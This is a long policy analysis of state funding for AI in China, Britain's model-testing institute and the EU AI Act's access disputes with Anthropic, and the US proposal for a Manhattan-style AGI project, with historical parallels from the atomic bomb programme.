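Wei Wei, head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, said at a press conference on 19 October 2026 that China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. That already exceeds the State Council's target for 2030, if officials still define "core" as they did in 2017. 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reports on the press conference, where Wei also spoke about the state's investments in AI companies.

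Besides buying shares, the state lowers what companies pay for computing and electricity, and steers buyers towards Chinese chips. Most official figures are announced amounts, and the sums companies have received can be much smaller.

### How the state funds invest

A government guidance fund is an investment fund that a ministry, province or city sets up to draw capital into industries it favours. The government puts in part of the money, and banks, state-owned companies and private investors put in the rest. Officials decide which industries qualify. Wang explains in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that managers of national funds usually let regional funds or private venture capital firms choose the companies, which know the industry better and can bring in more money. Each company gives up shares in return for the investment, so the state may recover its money if the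 company does well.

Over two decades, guidance funds have raised commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) across all industries. Investors usually pay these commitments in stages, as fund managers find companies to back. Wang adds that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. The state became more important as foreign investors withdrew. They took part in 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018, but only about 20 per cent in 2023. By 2024, state-owned capital made up 82 per cent of the new money going into venture funds.

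The best-known national fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which has financed China's chip industry since 2014. Its third phase, announced in 2024, is worth 344 billion yuan. The finance ministry, local governments and state banks supplied the money, and its managers are to invest in chipmaking equipment and materials, according to a Financial Times report cited in Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*. AI companies benefit indirectly if the factories that make their chips improve.

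In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI alone. Almost all of the money comes from the chip fund's third phase, according to 新浪网's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), an investment commentator's tally, so adding the two funds' totals counts that money twice. Late in 2025 the state planning body and the finance ministry added a 100 billion yuan venture guidance fund with three regional sub-funds. These invest in quantum technology, medicines and other fields as well as AI.

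| Fund | Announced size | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fund, third phase (2024) | 344 billion yuan | 60 billion committed to the national AI fund |
| National AI fund (January 2025) | 60 billion yuan | About 5.4 billion traceable by October 2026 |
| Venture guidance fund (late 2025) | 100 billion yuan | More than 25 deals by its regional sub-funds |
| China Internet Investment Fund (2017) | 100 billion yuan | Investors have paid in 30.1 billion |

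The national AI fund is the hardest to follow. Wei told reporters that it had invested in a number of good projects, but gave no names or amounts. The commentator found about 16 investments in company records and press reports, and the known payments added up to less than a tenth of the fund after 21 months. The real total may be higher, because the fund does not publish its holdings. Even so, the fund's 60 billion yuan is not a measure of what AI companies have already received.

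### State money in DeepSeek

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the chip fund was negotiating to lead DeepSeek's first sale of shares to outsiders. Companies in the fund's portfolio have tended to gain state-aligned customers and protection from regulators as well as cash, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026).

DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan in June, of which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in around 20 billion, according to a source who spoke to Jiang (2026) for *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The national AI fund invested about 980 million yuan. At the 350 billion yuan valuation reported by 财新网, that would buy 0.28 per cent of the company, which matches the stake in the commentator's tally. The AI fund's money comes from the chip fund, so the chip fund did back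 DeepSeek indirectly, but its share was very small and it did not lead the round.

The state fund reportedly got better terms than the other investors. They had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no vote and no right to sell for five years. The AI fund bought its shares directly and can vote them and sell them at any time, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. These terms come from a Reuters report, and The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not verify them. DeepSeek never announced the round. The best public evidence of its price is a stock-exchange filing by a luggage maker with a tiny indirect stake. The filing implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan, according to ARY News' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026).

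In the autumn, DeepSeek raised a further 105.5 billion yuan, over a fifth of it (more than 20 billion yuan) from state investors, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. The investment arms of China Mobile, a state telephone company, and CITIC Securities, a state-controlled broker, each took 7.65 per cent of the partnership through which the new investors hold their stakes, according to company records reported in IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*. If those percentages reflect what each investor paid, China Mobile's arm put in about 8 billion yuan, roughly eight times as much as the AI fund had in June.

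Neither round gave the state control through its shares. Most new investors have no vote, which led some state bodies to stay out, and Liang still holds about 67 per cent of the company, directly and indirectly. He has told investors that he remains committed to AGI and that DeepSeek has no interest in work that doesn't make its models more intelligent. The state now part-owns a company with that goal, but the national AI fund invested more in Kling, the video generator of the short-video company Kuaishou, than in DeepSeek, putting 1.4 billion yuan into Kling. This suggests that AGI is not the fund's first priority.

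### Cheaper computing and guaranteed customers

Many Chinese cities issue computing vouchers. A company that rents capacity from an approved data centre uses the voucher to pay part of the bill, and the city reimburses the data centre. In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers worth 600 million yuan. Vouchers help a start-up that needs a few hundred chips for a month, but they do little for a laboratory that owns a large cluster.

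In 2022 China began a national programme, "East Data, West Computing", to guide where companies build data centres. Coastal provinces have most of the customers but little spare land or power, so the planning body designated eight hubs, several of them far inland, and encourages companies to build there. The inland hubs suit work such as training models, which can happen a thousand kilometres from users, but not payment systems that must answer in milliseconds and so have to stay close to their users.

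Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, has 89 data centres built or planned, according to a Financial Times report cited in Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc thúc đẩy AI, cảnh báo cuộc đua đầu tư*. The report puts China's total data-centre capacity at about 24 gigawatts, with another 50 planned.

Local governments also subsidise electricity. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting the power bills of some large data centres by up to half if they used Chinese chips. Those chips use more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work, so the subsidy offsets part of the cost of choosing them.

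Other measures leave buyers less choice. Reuters reported in the same month, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips and remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30 per cent complete. In December the Financial Times reported that the government had put Huawei and Cambricon processors on an official purchasing list for public bodies. These are press reports of unpublished instructions, so their exact scope is uncertain.

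State-owned companies can invest in a young company and also buy from it. China Mobile has a 26-billion-yuan fund that had backed 58 projects by October 2026, about 43 of them in AI, quantum technology or robotics. The commentator's tally includes a quantum-computing company that was already selling to China Mobile's cloud business when the fund invested. The two then began joint research. This arrangement gives a young company revenue as well as capital, but it can also keep a weak supplier in business, because the customer would lose money on its shares in the supplier if it bought elsewhere.

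### How the scale compares with the United States

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field, puts private investment in AI during 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. This ratio of 23 to 1 overstates the American lead because private investment excludes direct contributions from guidance funds, vouchers, cheap power and public data centres. It also excludes spending by companies that fund themselves. Liang's hedge fund financed DeepSeek until 2026, so the company would have added nothing to the Chinese total for 2025. Its two funding rounds in 2026 raised about $23 billion, nearly twice China's total for the previous year.

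Private and state money are also hard to separate. When a private venture firm invests money it raised mostly from local governments, a database may record the deal as private. Some of the $12.4 billion could therefore already be state money.

Two estimates give a better idea of the state's share. The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman traced about $184 billion of government venture investment in Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year. Bank of America forecast in June 2025 that capital spending on AI in China would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, including up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion) from government. Adding $56 billion to Stanford's figure for China gives roughly $68 billion, just under a quarter of American private investment. This comparison is crude because it combines forecast spending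 on buildings and chips with purchases of company shares. It also understates the American lead, because Stanford's American figure leaves out what Google, Microsoft and other large companies spend on data centres from their own revenue.

State support therefore narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and OpenAI $122 billion in March, according to Outlook Business. China's entire national AI fund, including unspent money, is worth about an eighth of Anthropic's round.

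### The guidelines of 9 October 2026

The party's Central Committee and the State Council issued their *Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* on 9 October 2026. "New quality productive forces" is Xi's 2023 phrase for growth from technology and higher productivity. An official of the planning body said the document sets out 19 tasks for the current Five-Year Plan period, according to National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces*, which translated part of the text.

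In the tenth task, on AI, the leadership wants breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, a larger supply of computing, algorithms and data, and full implementation of AI Plus. It also repeats Xi's April 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The new national system falls under a separate task on key manufacturing technologies, so the leaders did not reserve it for AI or AGI. Their core indicator of success is total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, so a more capable model would count only once companies used it to produce more.

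The party and cabinet also told officials to avoid bubbles, blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into fashionable sectors, as Business Standard's *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026) reports. Officials responsible for large losses from blind investment will have to answer for them. China's leaders want AI to justify its cost, along with robots, electric vehicles and drones, which fits the view that they put adoption first. A government that thought the first country to reach AGI would win everything should tolerate a lot of waste, since any project might be the one that succeeds.

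However, the warning is weaker evidence about the leading laboratories, because it is aimed mainly at local governments that copy each other. A government that wanted to concentrate its chips on an AGI project would also tell minor cities to stop building AI parks.

Twelve days later, Beijing issued a companion document on linking research with industry. Until then, auditors could blame the managers of state funds for losing public assets when an investment failed, so managers preferred established companies. Under the new policy, managers who did their duty are not liable for failed investments, according to *AI 버블론 속 '커브길 추월'에 나선 중국* (2026), a column in the South Korean newspaper OhmyNews. The column adds that the document contains no budget figures. The two policies are compatible in principle, but somebody will have to decide after each failure whether the investment was blind or unlucky,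 so cautious managers may keep buying shares in companies that are already successful. The national AI fund's investments in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Kling look like such choices.

### Duplication and waste

Beijing has given this warning before. In August 2025 an official of the planning body promised to stop disorderly competition in AI and have each province build on its own strengths, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site. Xi had already cautioned local governments against repeating the overcapacity of the electric-car industry. That November the planning body complained that Chinese companies were making too many similar humanoid robots. China had more than 150 humanoid-robot companies by then, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries, according to Xataka's *China lleva años apostando por la IA y los humanoides*. The leadership repeated the warning in October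 2026, so the earlier ones probably had little effect. The planning body has conceded that some local governments chased new industries without making the reforms meant to accompany them, but it published no estimate of the cost.

Local officials have reasons to ignore such warnings. A mayor gets credit for a new AI company in his own city, but none for leaving the industry to a better-placed city nearby. Guidance funds strengthen this incentive when they invest on condition that a company moves to the area. Wang writes that the funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years but in practice expect results much sooner.

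She nevertheless argues that what looks like a bubble is partly industrial policy. In solar panels and electric cars, the state financed many companies, most failed, and the survivors became world leaders. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in two years, which on this view is part of the process. That count must use a very loose definition of an AI company, since Wei put the number in business at just over 6,600. The comparison with solar panels is less convincing for frontier models than for robots. Panel makers could all buy the machines they needed and expand together, but Chinese laboratories are competing for a limited number of good chips, so an extra laboratory can leave the best ones with less computing power.

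State investment also doesn't explain DeepSeek's early success. The company released R1, and then V4 in April 2026, before it took any outside capital. It may have benefited from public universities and other indirect help, but the funds invested only after it had proved itself. Data centres, at least, show no clear sign of overbuilding so far. The Financial Times report found that construction was keeping pace with demand.

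### What Chinese factories can supply

More money can't immediately buy chips that China's factories can't make. Domestic AI chips had 41 per cent of the Chinese market in the spring of 2026, according to 陳, in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%*, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands from Huawei. That share overstates the industry's strength, because with Nvidia's advanced chips largely absent, Chinese manufacturers can gain market share even when they can't meet demand. The Financial Times reported in May that China's AI chip output was a fraction of America's and that its chips were at least two generations behind.

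Vouchers and cheap electricity help companies pay for computing, but when chips are short, part of the subsidy is likely to end up as higher rents or chip prices. The third phase of the chip fund is meant to increase supply by improving Chinese equipment and materials, but new factories take years to build and longer to run well. The shortage may also explain part of the investment gap with the United States. An analyst quoted by Outlook Business argued that DeepSeek has no reason to match American computing budgets while it can't buy the most advanced American chips.

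Chinese chips are also easier to use for inference, the computing a finished model does when it answers a question, than for training. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run inference on Huawei's Ascend processors. Training a frontier model is harder because many thousands of chips must exchange results constantly for weeks, and a few faulty ones can hold up the rest. *千亿All in，AI回报却为零* (山自, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to try it at Ulanqab with at least 160,000 Ascend chips, which would be its first frontier training run on domestic hardware. Liang reportedly calls the plan his biggest gamble. If it succeeds, the state's long investment in chips will have given a Chinese laboratory a way to train frontier models without Nvidia. Otherwise, DeepSeek will still depend on foreign chips for its most important work, despite having plenty of money.

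## Britain and the European Union: responding without owning the leading laboratories

The Chinese government can buy shares in DeepSeek and tell public data centres whose chips to install. Britain and the European Union have no comparable power over the companies whose models worry them most. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and Google has owned London-based DeepMind since 2014. In response, Britain set up a public body to test companies' models, and the European Union passed a law. In 2026 both still needed the consent of a company in San Francisco, and at times that of the White House.

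### Downing Street and Bletchley Park, 2023

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. That month, thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

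On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces Britain's testing institute to this meeting. Sunak recalled that the three men warned him AI was improving ever faster and would greatly affect employment, security and the work of the state. He said the speed had surprised them too.

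The government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models a month before the meeting, so the meeting can't have prompted the funding. The money was chiefly meant to give Britain its own capability and to spread the use of safe models. The taskforce's purpose changed after the meeting. In June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety and chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned in the Financial Times of a race to "God-like AI", to chair the taskforce. By September it was hiring researchers to study the dangers of frontier models.

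Matt Clifford, a technology investor working inside government, prepared the summit with the diplomat Jonathan Black, and Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI. The evidence that Clifford and de Zoete influenced policy is mostly circumstantial. They and Hogarth held the relevant posts, and policy moved in the direction Hogarth had argued for in public. But Sunak may have picked advisers who already agreed with him, and the evidence that the laboratory heads influenced him is largely his own recollection.

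The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help to test new models before release. Sunak also announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute.

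The participants also commissioned a scientific review of AI's risks, and British officials still do much of the work on it. The institute shares the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) with Mila, a research centre in Quebec.

### Why Britain chose testing

A few days before the summit, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He also said that companies should not mark their own homework. A public testing body dealt with both concerns. Ministers could start one without an act of Parliament, though they needed money, computers and researchers who would otherwise work for the laboratories. The body also let Britain offer companies a skilled outside examination of their models without requiring them to accept a regulator.

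The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, belongs to the science ministry and, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023. Its researchers typically get a model before release and test it on tasks that malicious users could use to cause harm. Some cyber tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed system and find a hidden piece of text. Harder tests simulate a whole attack, where each step depends on the one before. When the institute tested an early version of Claude Mythos in April 2026, it found continued improvement on the puzzles and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. The second finding was more worrying, because a model that solves isolated puzzles may still be unable to carry out an attack on a real network.

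American officials worked with the British from early on. In late 2024 the two countries' institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. The American institute now receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, which is large for a body that does not regulate.

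In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. Days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, so the new name looked like a gesture to Washington. The institute's technical work changed less. Within a month it had published its approach to misuse and to loss of control, the danger most closely tied to AGI.

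### How Britain lost access to new models, and regained it

The institute was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without letting the institute test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The previous week, it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so at first the problem seemed confined to Anthropic.

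Some officials in London suspected instead that Anthropic had acted at the request of the Trump administration, according to a Financial Times report cited in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, though nobody had confirmed this. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to frontier models would mean. In late September Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get the two companies' next models either. This time the reports said the White House had asked the companies to wait for an American review.

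The White House then reversed the ban, according to The Telegraph, cited in Butcher (2026), *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never admitted that Britain had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But Narayan did say that anyone who relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

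The institute had become a valued tester through three years of good work, but the companies had given it access under voluntary agreements, so it had no legal claim when they ended that access.

### Attention without a law

The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In September 2026 the government's update on AI still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

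Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes them both.

The nearest thing to a new power is a clause that the government added to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers tabled it on 19 October and intend to set out the detail in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that if an energy company or data centre relied on a developer's model, officials could inspect that developer anywhere in the world, require it to test its models and penalise it if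 it refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information after an incident in which somebody lost control of an AI agent. Miller runs a business that sells protection against such agents, so he has a reason to find the clause too weak, but he also reports that the minister could not give MPs an example of what it would cover. Until the secondary legislation exists, nobody can say whether Britain has real power over frontier models.

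In November a House of Commons committee set out what a full law might contain. It wants a regulator, separate from the institute, that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or ban a release. The Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten gaps the MPs found, including the lack of any legal power to access models.

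The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had shown little interest in AI when he took office in July. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that the Financial Times called it "largely peripheral" for him then. In late November hackers forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. On 29 November the directors of the AI Security Institute, including Sunak's former adviser de Zoete, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

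The next day Burnham read their main conclusion to a committee of MPs. The directors were "highly uncertain", but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This is much better evidence of influence than anything from 2023, because the advice and the prime minister's use of it are both public and came a day apart. But it doesn't separate the letter's effect from the cyberattack's, which Burnham said was carried out with the help of AI tools.

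Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Budget had added £500 million for cyber defence, testing frontier models, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain leads in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people keep control of AI, developers disclose risks, independent experts can check their work, and the technology serves the public.

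Britain shows three of the four signs of a serious response. The prime minister spends time on AI, the Treasury has put money into it, and Britain is negotiating with other states. The fourth, control over models, is missing. This arguably matters less than it seems. A law drafted in 2023 might have fitted that year's chatbots but missed the software agents that caused trouble in 2026, whereas the institute could change its tests within weeks. Unlike a law, the institute also reports its findings directly to ministers.

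Britain has studied advanced AI seriously for three years, but it still controls AI mostly through requests. This arrangement works only while everybody cooperates. If the institute found a model too dangerous to release, ministers could do little except ask the company to hold it back. The government's attention to AI also depends on who is in office, and Britain has had three prime ministers since Bletchley. Burnham became as concerned as Sunak had been in 2023 only after four months in office and a cyberattack. A regulator with legal duties would have kept working in the meantime.

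The government has chosen to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is some sense in this, because a small market acting alone might simply get models later. But the G20 includes the United States, whose president has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham himself told MPs that the world could not wait that long.

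### The European Union: a law first

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, after more than three years of work. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models pass. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

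On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commons committee wants a similar law for Britain.

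When Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April 2026, the company gave it to about 40 partner organisations, such as Amazon, Apple and Google, and to the British institute, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get access. The British institute's long record with Anthropic probably made the difference, since Britain had no legal power to use as leverage.

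The EU made faster progress with OpenAI, which gave it access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. By then the Commission had held "four or five" meetings with Anthropic, according to CNBC reporting cited in Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*. Anthropic told the Commission that it needed permission from the American government, which reportedly opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments.

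On 1 June news outlets reported that Anthropic was granting the EU access to its Mythos model. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who more cautiously welcomed developments on "potential future access". ENISA had an offer of access, but the conditions were not yet settled. One question was how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos, since a public agency that uses an outside company's model to search its networks for flaws may show that company where the flaws are.

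Later in June, a US export order temporarily shut foreign users out of Mythos, which further complicated the talks. Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, more than three months after the offer. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls the EU's achievement "only partial". ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

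Access came less than six weeks after the Commission's new powers took effect, so the law may have given Brussels some leverage. But Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and the access went to ENISA, although the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Act also applies to models that a company places on the European market, and a developer that shares a model with only a few chosen partners can argue that it hasn't done so. Companies are most likely to restrict their most dangerous models in this way, so the law is least certain to reach those models.

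### What a foreign government can cut off

The AI Act can set conditions for selling in Europe, but it can't make a company sell there or override an American export order. If the US government forbids Anthropic to share a model and the EU demands to see it, Anthropic will presumably obey the US government, which can prosecute its executives. Britain's voluntary agreements fail in the same situation, and sooner, because a company needs no legal reason to stop cooperating.

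European governments also need these models for defence. The same skill that makes Mythos dangerous helps its users find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them, while allies without access have to wait. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November that the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

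Stricter rules could make the delays longer. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulatory friction. The higher EU figure fits her argument, but Britain had no law on frontier models, so such a law can explain only part of the delays and withheld releases.

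Cooperation among the excluded states helps only a little. Britain's AI Security Institute says it agreed to work more closely with Australia's institute in May 2026 and with Germany in June. These countries can share methods and findings, but not a model that its developer has withheld from all of them. Tom Ough, a writer quoted by The Week, suggests that Britain build on open-weight models and greatly expand its data centres. Britain would keep any weights it had downloaded, but it would still depend on foreign companies to publish the next model. Several of the strongest publishers, including DeepSeek, are Chinese.

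## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

Britain and the European Union have to ask American companies for access to the strongest models. The US government could build such models itself, as it built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher predicted that it would, and a commission that advises Congress recommended it.

### An essay and a recommendation

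OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. In June he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

Aschenbrenner extrapolates the growth of computing power and the steady improvement of algorithms to the point where models can do the work of AI researchers. Those models would then speed up AI research and soon produce superintelligence, which would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He argues that a start-up can't protect superintelligence from foreign spies, so the state will step in. In a summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he expects "some form of government AGI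 project" by 2027 or 2028. The government might work with the laboratories through contracts or a joint venture, much as the Pentagon works with aircraft makers, rather than confiscate them.

The forecast depends on Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027, because officials would have no reason to take over the laboratories that year if AGI were twenty years away. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this case relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

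Influential people read the essay, including Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, who praised it on social media. Aschenbrenner used the attention to start a hedge fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). He therefore has a financial interest in other people believing that AGI is near.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, made the proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Of its 32 recommendations, the top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission's twelve members unanimously approved the report on 19 November 2024.

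The commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the US system for defence orders. A supplier must fill a DX order before any lower-rated or ordinary order, so a chipmaker would serve the AGI project before its other customers. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would work through contracts with AI companies. The commission did not specify a funding amount (Digital Watch, *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*).

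### What the commission knew about China

The commission attached no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme to its recommendation. Its summary says that the United States leads in most of the things AI depends on, such as computing power and algorithms, and that China is advancing rapidly. More generally, the commission argues in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that whoever leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power. The report's statement that the two countries are "neck and neck", which The Decoder quotes, refers to critical technologies as a group. The commission put the United States ahead on AI models.

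The commission had also heard testimony from CSET about Chinese investment in AI and the institutions behind its commercial development. This testimony is evidence of a large industry, which could exist without any plan to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, went further and told reporters that China was racing towards AGI.

In November 2024, the public record of official Chinese interest in AGI consisted mainly of one sentence from a Politburo meeting, a state institute in Beijing and some local programmes. DeepSeek did not release R1 until two months later. The commissioners may have known more than they published, since they received classified briefings and could put sensitive findings in a classified annex. But the evidence they published doesn't establish that China had a programme to race against.

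This does not make the recommendation foolish. The physicists who urged Roosevelt to act in 1939 had little evidence of a German bomb project either. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and American investigators learned this in November 1944 from papers captured in Strasbourg. Work on the American bomb continued anyway, which shows that a government can start a programme out of fear of a rival and carry on after the reason has gone.

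### How governments came to believe in the bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written. Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make possible "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to Roosevelt in October. Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for graphite and uranium. Little happened over the next eighteen months, according to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986).

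In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that an aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, which Einstein had thought might be too heavy. They estimated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 would be enough, if engineers could separate this rare isotope from ordinary uranium. The real amount is tens of kilograms, but an aircraft could still carry the weapon. Their calculation also gave other scientists a specific claim to check.

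The British government appointed a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to assess whether an atomic bomb was feasible. In July 1941 they reported that it was, that it would need about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, and that it could be ready by the end of 1943. They put the cost of a plant at £5 million. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took these findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out whether the United States could build the bomb and at what price. Roosevelt approved full-scale construction in June 1942, after the country had entered the war. By the end of 1945 the government had spent about $1.9 billion.

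Joseph Stalin's spies sent him the British findings in the autumn of 1941, at about the time Bush briefed Roosevelt. Stalin allowed a small project, which began in earnest in 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme with almost unlimited resources. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin did not take the weapon seriously until Hiroshima.

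A warning from Einstein, the most famous scientist in the world, had led the US government to spend $6,000 on materials. A credible technical estimate, brought to Roosevelt by an official he trusted, led to a real programme. The same estimate did not persuade Stalin, who distrusted his spies' reports and was fighting an invasion. He changed course only after the bomb had been demonstrated.

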